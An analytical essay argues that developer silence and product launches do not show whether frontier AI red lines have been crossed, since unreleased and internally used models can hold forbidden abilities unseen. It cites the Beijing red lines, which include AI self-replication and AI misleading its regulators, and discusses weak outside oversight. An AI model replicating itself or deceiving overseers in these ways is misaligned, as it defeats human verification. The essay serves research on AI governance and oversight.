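# Unreleased and internally used AI models, and why product launches do not show whether red lines have been crossed

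## Restraint that depends on breaches revealing themselves

Red lines in artificial intelligence are proposed limits on what AI systems may do and on what people may do with them. Unlike ordinary safety standards, red lines are absolute, so AI systems, their developers and their users must not cross them under any circumstances. Most proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anyone who hopes to enforce a red line must explain how a breach would be discovered, which is hard when the model has never left the company that trained it.

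An early list of red lines came out of the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing in March 2024. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computer science, attended, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five lines. Systems should be unable to replicate or improve themselves unless people have explicitly approved the step and helped with it, and replication includes building new systems of similar or greater ability. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. Two more lines concern gaining undue power and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. The last is that no system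 should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four.

A broader campaign followed in September 2025, when civil-society groups launched a petition, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers divide their examples into forbidden uses, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system, and forbidden behaviours, such as self-replication without human authorisation, much as in the Beijing list. They endorse no particular set of lines and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. The World Economic Forum (2025) has published a similar short list, which includes unauthorised self-replication, break-ins to computer systems and help with weapons of mass destruction.

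These proposals differ on when a line counts as crossed. The Beijing participants wrote mostly about what a system is able to do, so a model could breach the line on replication on the day its training ends, on its developer's own machines, before any customer has used it. The Global Call's organisers restrict different stages in different examples. They would prohibit the *development* of systems that nobody can switch off after humans lose control of them, the *deployment* of systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, and the "uncontrolled release" of cyberattack agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. A public launch would visibly break a ban on release, but a developer could break a ban on development without any public event.

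### Signals, inspections and announcements

A breach can come to light through a physical signal, through an inspection, or through an announcement by the violator.

An atmospheric nuclear test produces a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris that winds carry across borders, so other states can detect it whatever the responsible government admits. A model that acquires a forbidden ability produces no comparable signal. A data centre uses power and gives off heat in much the same way whether or not the model inside it can help design a weapon. Some forbidden *acts* do leave traces outside, as a cyberattack does for its victims, but the ability to carry one out can go unnoticed while it is unused.

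Inspectors can find breaches that the violator has not made public, though they usually need legal access. The Global Call's organisers point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. They suggest an international body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would develop auditing standards and check companies' systems independently. As a more basic first step, the IDAIS participants asked for domestic registration of models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that governments can see the most advanced AI within their borders. Neither group, then, meant to rely on violators to disclose their own breaches. But the Global Call's organisers acknowledge that no single global authority for AI exists, and where there is no inspection, detecting breaches depends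 more on what companies announce.

A *self-revealing breach* is a violation that becomes public without inspection, either because the violator announces it or because the act itself exposes it. *Self-revealing restraint* is a prohibition whose enforcement depends on breaches being self-revealing. A ban on atmospheric nuclear tests can work this way because the physical effects of a test reveal it. When people can break a ban quietly, in a clinic or on a company's servers, it can work this way only if violators want the world to know.

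### The gene-edited babies

He Jiankui (He is the surname), who was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, is the best example of a violator who exposes a breach by seeking public credit for it.

The line he crossed was real, but its limits were unclear. At the first international summit on human gene editing, in 2015, the participants declared it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" of heritable editing until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. His experiment violated that consensus, according to the review article *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*. Chinese ministerial guidance from 2003 also prohibited the procedure, though *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) noted that the guidance might not have the force of law. But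 in early 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials might be permissible under strict criteria.

In June 2017 He Jiankui met the first two couples to seek their consent. Eight couples eventually enrolled, and in each the man had HIV. His team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. By April 2018 one of the women was pregnant, and in October she gave birth to twin girls. Any changes in the girls' reproductive cells could pass to their descendants.

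The first news report came about seventeen months after that first consent meeting. Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019) reports that Ryan Ferrell, the publicist whom He Jiankui hired, later listed about sixty people outside the study, including a Nobel laureate, who had known or suspected what was going on. Several raised objections with He directly, but the experiment continued. In July 2017, with the trial already under way, He Jiankui told a conference at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York that the field should move slowly and cautiously, but he did not mention the trial.

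He hoped for wide publicity. In an ethics statement, his team predicted that the work would surpass the invention of in vitro fertilisation, which had earned its developer a Nobel Prize. He commissioned an opinion poll, submitted a paper to *Nature* and gave interviews to the Associated Press. He told the agency's Marilynn Marchione that he wanted to set an example as well as be the first. He also discussed opening a clinic with a New York fertility doctor and, according to Science, asked a consultant to find investors for a company in "genetic medical tourism". He and Ferrell planned to go public a month or two after the second gene-editing summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018, with a journal article and an exclusive news story appearing together.

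He Jiankui had always meant to announce his work, but a reporter published the story first. *Nature* requires authors to register human trials before they submit a paper, and He Jiankui wanted the journal's approval, so on 8 November he posted a description of his trial, after the fact, in a Chinese public registry. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found the entry and published the story on 25 November. He Jiankui released his videos and confirmed the births only after that. The magazine's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reconstructs this sequence. The case is therefore a less pure example of self-announcement than people tend to remember, because the reporter, not the scientist, chose the day.

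Condemnation came within hours. His university disowned the work, *Nature* cancelled its review, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists called the research "crazy" in a signed declaration. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about 430,000 US dollars. Two colleagues received lighter sentences, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). The judges held that the three had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain".

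The order of events matters most for a theory of enforcement. The announcement came after the breach, and by the time anyone outside the circle could object, the twins were a month old and a second woman was pregnant. Publicity made punishment possible but came too late to prevent either pregnancy.

Outsiders also depended on the violator for facts, even after the case became public. He Jiankui disclosed the second pregnancy on stage in Hong Kong, but the public learned of the third baby's birth only from the court's verdict, as reported in Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. A year after the scandal, the geneticist Dana Carroll told MIT Technology Review that, as far as he knew, nobody independent had taken a blood sample from the twins to verify the edit.

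Relying on announcements also misses violators who stay quiet. Henry Greely, a law professor at Stanford, estimates that hundreds or even thousands of scientists could have done the experiment if they had the money and were foolish enough, according to the Financial Times' *Jailed for gene-editing, a notorious scientist is not done yet* (2026). If one of them had done it without wanting fame, there might have been no registry entry or video. Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, told Scientific American that the prison sentences would deter similar misconduct in China, and he may well be right. But they also give anyone who is not deterred a strong reason to keep quiet.

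### Why frontier AI looked similar

AI developers have long tended to publicize their advances. A company with a better model could win customers by announcing it. The announcement could also help it recruit researchers, who like to work where the field is advancing, and raise money from investors, who look for signs of progress. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how companies use their own models, describes selling access to outside customers as the industry's current business model. It adds that the public learns about the capabilities of commercially available systems at launch or shortly afterwards. This information usually comes in a system card, a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

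If developers always behaved this way, a red line on AI would need few systems for detecting breaches. Developers would soon launch and announce any model with a startling new ability, even a forbidden one, because they would want the credit and the revenue. Regulators could read the announcements and act on them.

Having a model and launching it are different acts, though that picture treats them as nearly the same. *Release* means making a model available to the public or to paying customers, while *internal deployment* means using it inside the company that developed it. A company can deploy a model internally indefinitely without releasing it, and if a red line limits what a model is able to do, a model with the prohibited capability crosses it whether or not it is released.

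### The argument in steps

The case against treating launches as a check on red lines has four premises.

1. Self-revealing restraint works only if breaches become public. No government, court or rival can respond to a violation that nobody outside the company has heard of.
2. What the public sees of frontier AI is mainly launches and benchmark scores, that is, results on standard sets of test tasks.
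3. Much frontier capability exists before a launch or without one, in models that await release, that serve only their developer's own staff, or that the developer has decided to keep back.
4. Developers gain little by announcing such capability.

Therefore silence from developers is not evidence of compliance.

Premise 1 concerns what enforcement needs. The inference about silence rests on the other three, which concern what outsiders would see if a breach had happened. A little probability makes the inference exact. Suppose that a developer who has respected a red line never reports a breach, and that a developer who has crossed it stays silent with probability *s*. By Bayes' rule, the odds of compliance after a period of silence are

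odds after silence = odds before ÷ *s*.

In an invented example, an observer starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that a developer has crossed a line, which means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of compliance. If violators keep quiet only one time in ten (*s* = 0.1), silence raises the odds to 40 to 1 and the suspicion falls to about 2 per cent. Restraint that depends on breaches revealing themselves works in this case. If violators keep quiet nine times in ten, the odds rise only to about 4.4 to 1 and the suspicion remains at 18 per cent, so the observer has learned almost nothing by waiting.

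Taken literally, the conclusion holds only when *s* equals 1, since at any lower value silence is some evidence that no breach has occurred. In practice, it is easier to defend the weaker claim that, for frontier AI, *s* is high enough that silence should provide little reassurance.

The value of *s* also depends on when the observer looks. In October 2018 He Jiankui was still silent about what he had done, even though he wanted worldwide fame. By the end of November he had told a packed hall in Hong Kong. For an AI developer, the equivalent delay runs from when a model acquires an ability to when the company talks about it. Premise 3 is relevant to how long that delay lasts, and premise 4 to whether it ends. A critic could accept that companies hold unreleased models and still reject the conclusion by showing that the delays are short or that developers talk about such models anyway. The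 critic could also object that *s* covers only the developer's own silence, and that someone else may report the news first, as Regalado did.

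## What exists only inside AI companies, and how far ahead it is

How much a developer's silence should reassure anyone depends partly on what the developer could be withholding. AI companies keep several different things internal, and some of them never become products, so a distrustful observer can't learn about everything just by waiting for the next release.

### What stays inside

The most ordinary case is a model awaiting release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that developers tested and refined the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internally for months before releasing them. In October 2026 Microsoft had such a model, MAI-Base-2. It trained the model on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days in August and September and published results on 15 October while training continued, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta*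 (2026). Microsoft claimed only that the model beat the competing open-weight models it had tested, which anyone can download. An unreleased model is therefore not necessarily ahead of those already on sale.

Companies may also keep a version of a model without refusal training, the step that teaches a product to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons. This version has the same knowledge but refuses less. Stix and colleagues list safeguards among the things that may differ between an internal system and its released counterpart. The product does launch in this case, but a customer who asks it a dangerous question sees a refusal and learns little about whether the model could have answered.

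Some systems serve research or in-house work and were never meant for sale. Google's engineers have used "Gemini for Google", an internal-only coding assistant that the company trained on its proprietary data. A less clear-cut example is the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In late August 2025, after OpenAI had launched GPT-5, AI Frontiers noted that the olympiad model would not be released for months.

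A developer can also finish a model and then withhold it. OpenAI did this with Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker's voice from a 15-second recording. The company showed it to a small group of partners in 2024 and held off on a wider release because of the risk of misuse. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, including a marked jump in cyber capabilities, before releasing it.

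The hardest model to classify is one that anyone can buy but that its developer runs on a scale few customers could afford. The developer can let the model work on one question for much longer, or run thousands of copies and divide a task among them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that using more computing power while a model is running can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training would suggest.

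A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a single attempt at a hard problem succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and that a program can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The chance that 500 independent attempts include at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99 per cent.

A customer who tries twice will probably conclude that the model cannot solve the problem. Repeated attempts help less than they would if they were independent, because copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Still, by making many attempts, the developer may get results that its customers never see, even if it has no secret model.

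### Two definitions of internal deployment

Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as internal deployment. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" and count any model that a company uses for *privileged tasks*, even if customers can also buy it. They define these as tasks that materially shape the company's own research, development or operational infrastructure, and they list AI research, machine-learning engineering, training data generation, model evaluations, safety research and the upkeep of core infrastructure.

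Their reason is that most of the questions an outsider would ask stay the same either way, such as how long the model works without supervision and who checks the changes it makes to the next model's training. They prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that only, or almost only, the developer can use. They accept that such models bring risks of their own, since outsiders will find it especially hard to judge what the most advanced ones can do, and so what a thief could do with them.

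The definitions can classify the same model differently, as with GPT-6.2 Sol, one of OpenAI's newest released models. Many OpenAI employees use it as their default model for technical and non-technical work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It doesn't meet the exclusive-use definition because customers can buy it too, but it meets the privileged-tasks definition once someone uses it to, for example, debug a training run.

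If OpenAI ran a thousand copies of the same model as a team, it would be less clear whether the exclusive-use definition applied. Stix and colleagues write about AI *systems*, which include prompts, retrieval databases and other settings as well as the model. A team of agents with its own instructions and tools could therefore be a separate system, available only to the developer, even though the model inside it is on sale. The argument is weaker if the company only gives one copy more time to think. It is hard to say how much extra computing makes a different system.

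The privileged-tasks definition covers both arrangements if the work shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure. If the developer instead used its thousand copies to look for security flaws in another company's software, the definition might not apply, because the task would not obviously shape either one. Yet a red line on cyberattacks is meant to cover such activity. Neither definition covers a finished model that sits unused on a server. The term "unreleased model" is more useful for a red line on what a model can do, because it depends on neither sale nor use. The privileged-tasks definition comes closer for a red line on what a company does with a model, though it should extend to dangerous work of any kind.

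### How many months ahead

The simplest measure of the internal lead is how long a model exists inside the company before outsiders can use it. Ideally, the count would start on the first day of internal use, but developers seldom give that date. The table therefore counts from the earliest dated event available, which differs from case to case.

| System | Earliest dated event | Access or disclosure outside | Interval |
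|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Training finished, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | First developed, late 2022 | Preview for a few partners, March 2024 | About 15 months, to the preview only |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Test by METR, March 2026; start of internal use undated | Risk report published, April 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Latest training data, April 2026 | Release began 3 September 2026 | At most about 5 months |
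| MAI-Base-2 (Microsoft) | Training of the base model, August to September 2026 | Results published 15 October 2026, no release | Still running at that date |

OpenAI itself gave the dates for GPT-4 and Voice Engine. It tested and adjusted GPT-4 during the seven months after training ended, so some staff were probably using the model for most of that time.

The most important missing date for Mythos Preview is when internal use began. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that staff used the model widely "during the later stages of its development", and they mention a 24-hour period of alignment tests before Anthropic opened it to wide internal use. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had an early version in March, and internal use may have begun well before then.

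The figure for GPT-6 Astra is a rough upper limit. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026. A model cannot have learned from April's data before April, so the released version is unlikely to have been in use for more than about five months when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access, first for selected organisations and then for paying users over the following days. OpenAI's staff could have had earlier versions, trained on older data, before that.

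These cases suggest a lead of several months for general-purpose models, with considerable uncertainty, and a longer one when the developer is worried about misuse. The lead is longest just before a launch, and some of it remains afterward if the developer is already running the next model.

Months can be turned into a rough difference in capability. METR measures models by *task length*: how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half of the time. If task length doubles every *d* months and the internal model is *m* months ahead on the same trend, then

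task length inside ÷ task length outside = 2^(m/d).

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an internal model with a six-month lead could handle tasks 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long as the best released model could. If the released model could handle tasks that take a person ten hours, the internal one could handle tasks of about 28 hours. The ratio depends heavily on the doubling time, so the same six-month lead means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. METR's earlier estimate of roughly seven months, which AI Frontiers cited in August 2025, would give a ratio of only 1.8.

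This is a conversion, not a measurement. It assumes that the internal model follows the same trend as released models, and it does not measure any particular ability. A model with 2.8 times the task length might be no better at designing a pathogen, or it might be much better. METR said in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so it could not confirm the 28 hours in the example.

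### OpenAI's perplexity figures

A developer could avoid the conversion by running the same test on its released and unreleased models and publishing both results. OpenAI did something close to this on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores for its models since GPT-3.5 in a post titled *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually guard such numbers as trade secrets.

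The scores concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how surprised the model is by the tokens that really follow. If the model gave the real tokens in a passage of *n* tokens the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, qₙ, then

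log-perplexity = −(log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ) ÷ n,

and perplexity is the exponential of that number. A model that has narrowed each choice to ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10. A model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0. Lower is better. The developer computes the score on *held-out* data, which the model did not see in training, because otherwise the model could do well by memorising.

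OpenAI's test data come from its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He associates a model at about 0.76 with the first run of answers to open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year. He expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. According to The Free Press Journal, he writes that OpenAI does not know what these abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

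The differences between the scores look larger when converted to probabilities. The table assumes natural logarithms, as is usual in the field. The last column shows the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual next token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
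| Model that began solving open problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Window where OpenAI expects new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50 to 51% |

The distance from 0.76 to that window is 0.06 to 0.08, about the same as the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI's chart also includes a model that it has not released. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, the newest released generation, as a huge leap, and notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. OpenAI itself reported this internal lead.

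It is hard to say what the gap means in practice. Perplexity describes the *base model*, which has only been through pretraining. Developers then draw out its latent abilities with other methods, such as reinforcement learning, so a new base model with a record score may not yet be able to do much useful work. In that case, the gap indicates abilities that OpenAI will soon have but its staff cannot use yet.

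A company's internal models could also be far more capable than its products without this chart showing a gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, but GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that this written-out reasoning, called chain-of-thought, greatly increases capabilities without lowering perplexity.

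Another of those weaknesses is that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Even a perfect predictor would make some errors, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable. If that score were 0.50 (an invented number), a drop from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove 16 per cent of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove 31 per cent. Pachocki expects something like this, with smaller gains in perplexity corresponding to larger leaps in intelligence.

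A model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a new model that is more confident than the old one will have worse perplexity unless its accuracy rises enough to match. Suppose each question in a test has two possible answers. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 has a log-perplexity of about 0.33. A model that is right 92 per cent of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.99 scores about 0.38, which is worse, because the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily.

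The scores may also not be consistent over the years. OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, the model has to predict more text at each step, so a better model could get a similar score. The change might therefore explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its held-out data set is small.

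Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each trains on different data. Microsoft has attempted one anyway, and its base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he also cautioned that different companies' scores are not directly comparable.

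Most of the other reactions Mowshowitz collected were favourable. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for tracking progress and setting limits, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. This is the most serious of the comments for anyone who wants to draw red lines around abilities, because a developer may know its model's exact score without knowing what the model can do.

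Pachocki proposes that developers use the measure to set limits, agreeing not to go beyond certain scores until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, as shown by some concrete milestone. He named no first limit or date, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* found no report of another developer agreeing to the plan. A company could cross such a limit before any launch, as with the Beijing line on replication, and the only evidence would be its own measurement on data outsiders cannot see. The limit could work only if someone other than the developer checked the score.

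### How much of the work internal models do

Companies also publish figures on how much they rely on AI in their own work. These figures show whether models are already doing important work before a launch or without one, but they do not directly measure how far internal models are ahead of released ones.

Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI by late 2024. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Stix and colleagues cite his forecast as an early sign of the trend. It was too early, but not by much for Anthropic, where AI wrote more than 80 per cent of merged code in May 2026, according to *When AI builds itself*.

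The share of code written by AI is weak evidence of who decides what to build. Anthropic tried to measure that too, in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a reason for caution. The company has also reported that staff who used Mythos Preview became on average four times as productive, a figure that Charnock and colleagues cite.

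OpenAI has published fewer percentages. It has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for a Codex release. Pachocki says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. But in a footnote that The Free Press Journal summarises, he attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

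Except for the Mythos Preview figure, these figures do not separate unreleased models from products that customers can buy. If a company's engineers write most of their code with a model that is already on sale, the share of code written by AI can be very high while the internal lead is close to zero. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more informative measure, the fraction of a company's internal computing for running models that goes to models on privileged tasks. This would show how much of the work those models do. They also suggest that developers describe how those models' abilities differ from those of public models, which would show how far ahead the internal models are.

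### Counting only the systems that became known

All of these estimates have a selection bias, because outsiders can calculate a lag only for a system that somebody eventually disclosed. A model that a company trained, used for a year and deleted without disclosing it does not appear in the table.

Even among models that are eventually released, the recent record is biased towards short delays. If a company starts using one new model every month and releases half of them after 3 months and the other half after 18, the average delay is 10.5 months. But an observer looking at the end of the first year would see only the models with the 3-month delay and conclude that the company releases everything quickly. The short interval for GPT-6 Astra is therefore poor evidence that delays have shrunk since GPT-4, because any model from the same months that OpenAI is holding for longer would not yet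 be in the record.

A list of well-known cases may exaggerate the typical delay, even though it leaves out the longest delays. People remember Voice Engine because OpenAI held it back for so long, but few would record a minor update that spent two weeks in testing. Five systems from three companies are too few to show which of the two errors is larger.

A better method would be to choose a date and ask every company for its most capable model on that day, whether or not it planned to release it. The sample would then not depend on which models the companies later announced. METR came close to this in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Charnock and colleagues describe it as the first assessment of its kind across companies. This method still relies on each company to identify its most capable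 model truthfully, and it misses the models of developers that do not take part.

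## Why a developer may gain little by announcing an internal system

He Jiankui wanted credit, which he could get only through publicity. An AI company, however, can get much of the value of a powerful internal model without telling anyone that it exists. If developers gain little by announcing what they have, as premise 4 claims, they may keep a model secret for longer than the few months that usually pass between training and launch.

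### What release brings, and what internal use brings

Announcing a model without releasing it brings only some of the rewards of a launch. The news may impress investors and job applicants, but nobody can pay to use the model. A developer whose model isn't ready for sale therefore has to weigh a gain in reputation against any drawbacks of announcing it.

A model that designs good experiments is just as useful to its developer if nobody outside the company has heard of it. Stix and colleagues argue that the largest gain from internal use may come from automating AI researchers, a frontier company's scarcest and most valuable workers. They cite John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose median estimate for when AI would fully automate his own job was 2029. A company that could run enough copies of a model able to do this work might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens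 of millions. Revenue from selling access to the model might soon look small compared with the gains from that research.

A research lead may also grow over time, because each better model speeds up work on the next. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that the first company to reach transformative capabilities internally would gain compounding advantages in research or operations. Selling access would reduce that lead, since rivals' engineers could use the model in their own research. Stix and colleagues therefore expect that companies may hold back their most capable systems until they have a "champion", and may also stop sharing information about them.

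Low running costs are weak support for secrecy, because they give a leading developer a reason to sell quickly, before a rival takes the customers. Stix and colleagues use these costs to explain why the market might be "winner takes all". They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost 40 million dollars to train but only a few cents per query to run, so that a leader can serve a huge market cheaply. The case for secrecy depends instead on a research lead being worth more than the sales lost by keeping a model internal, and outsiders have little data to test whether it is.

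The record so far is mixed. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched six months later. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, says its only goal and product is a safe superintelligence, so its earlier models will probably never go on sale. But the largest developers were still launching flagship models in the second half of 2026. They need money for computing power, and one model can serve customers and staff at the same time. At those companies, the incentive to keep models in-house has so far delayed launches but not ended them.

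### What an announcement costs

Rivals can learn from even a modest disclosure. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a company that reveals a new pretraining run well before release by saying how its internal models relate to its public ones. A description of how staff use a model could show competitors a use they had not thought of. OpenAI accepted that its perplexity figures would help rivals.

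An announcement may also speed up the race between developers. If one company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might withhold news of their best systems partly to avoid this. A developer can therefore have both public-spirited and commercial reasons for keeping quiet, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which matters more.

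Announcing an internal model could also attract thieves. Kwon and Casper point out that a model that automates research may be more valuable than anything on the market, and that foreign governments may try to steal it. Protecting it properly could mean cutting it off from the internet, monitoring insiders and vetting suppliers, which costs money and slows research down. A company that hasn't finished putting these protections in place has a reason not to announce the model. Charnock and colleagues add that describing specific safeguards could show attackers how to get past them.

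A company that admits its models work for long periods with little human review may also attract regulators' attention. Charnock and colleagues also repeat METR's concern that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely. I think this matters more for red lines than any leak to a competitor, because a company that never tests for a forbidden ability can truthfully say it hasn't found one.

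Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these drawbacks by publishing general summaries, delaying the sensitive parts, and giving details only to regulators or to auditors under confidentiality agreements. Openness can also earn the trust of governments and let a company present itself as the most responsible in its field. Developers sometimes publicise models that they have not released. But while confidentiality can keep a secret from rivals and thieves, it doesn't protect a company from a regulator who reads the details and might punish a breach. Charnock and colleagues concede that sharing findings privately cannot stop regulators from judging a company's practices inadequate.

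### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, usually using the example of a company that knows more about its value than investors do. George Akerlof showed in 1970 that a market can break down when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that this can be avoided if sellers can prove what they know, because they will then all end up disclosing it.

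The argument is known as *unravelling*. Suppose companies have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and investors value any silent company at the average of the silent ones. If everyone is silent, that average is 0.5, so every company above 0.5 does better by revealing its quality. The average of those still silent is then 0.25, so every company above 0.25 reveals its quality too. The average keeps halving until only the worst company has nothing to gain by speaking. Investors should therefore treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

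If frontier AI worked this way, developers would announce their internal models even without a legal duty to do so. But the result assumes that the company always has the information, that investors know it does, and that disclosure costs nothing (Duke University lecture slides, 2025).

Robert Verrecchia dropped the second assumption in 1983. As Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of slides on his paper, a manager who has to pay to disclose will release news above some threshold of quality and withhold the rest. Investors know this and still cannot force the information out, because for a company just below the threshold the higher valuation would not cover the cost. When qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and disclosure costs *c* (less than 0.5), the company at the threshold *t* is indifferent between speaking and silence:

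*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

A cost of 0.3 therefore silences every company below 0.6.

Zhu notes that the cost may fall over time, which lowers the threshold and could explain why companies report some news late. If *c* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, a company at 0.5 that had been silent will disclose its news. The cost may also fall in AI, where a training method is most worth hiding while rivals lack it. Once they have caught up, the developer loses little by discussing it. Commercial secrecy of this kind tends to end by itself, but a developer that keeps quiet because it has crossed a red line may have the same reason to keep quiet years later.

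The other assumption fails when outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news that would move the share price but not change future earnings. Disclosing such news would not help rivals. One answer is that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news yet.

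For an AI developer, having no news could mean not having tested the model. Suppose that speaking is free and that a developer has tested its model with probability *q*. Untested models average 0.5, and tested ones stay unannounced if they fall below the threshold *t*. The threshold then equals the average of everyone who is silent:

*t* = [(1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *q* × *t*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *q* × *t*].

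If nine in ten developers have tested their models, *t* is about 0.24, and it rises to about 0.41 if only half have. The more common untested models are, the more easily a developer with a disappointing result can pass for one that hasn't run tests, and the same is true of a developer that has found a forbidden ability.

A developer can also disclose some information and withhold the rest. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, developed a theory of selective disclosure for managers who hold some information that is useful to rivals and some that is not. An AI company might publish a benchmark score but not the method behind it. Outsiders would then see a company that shares a lot and might not notice which subject it avoided.

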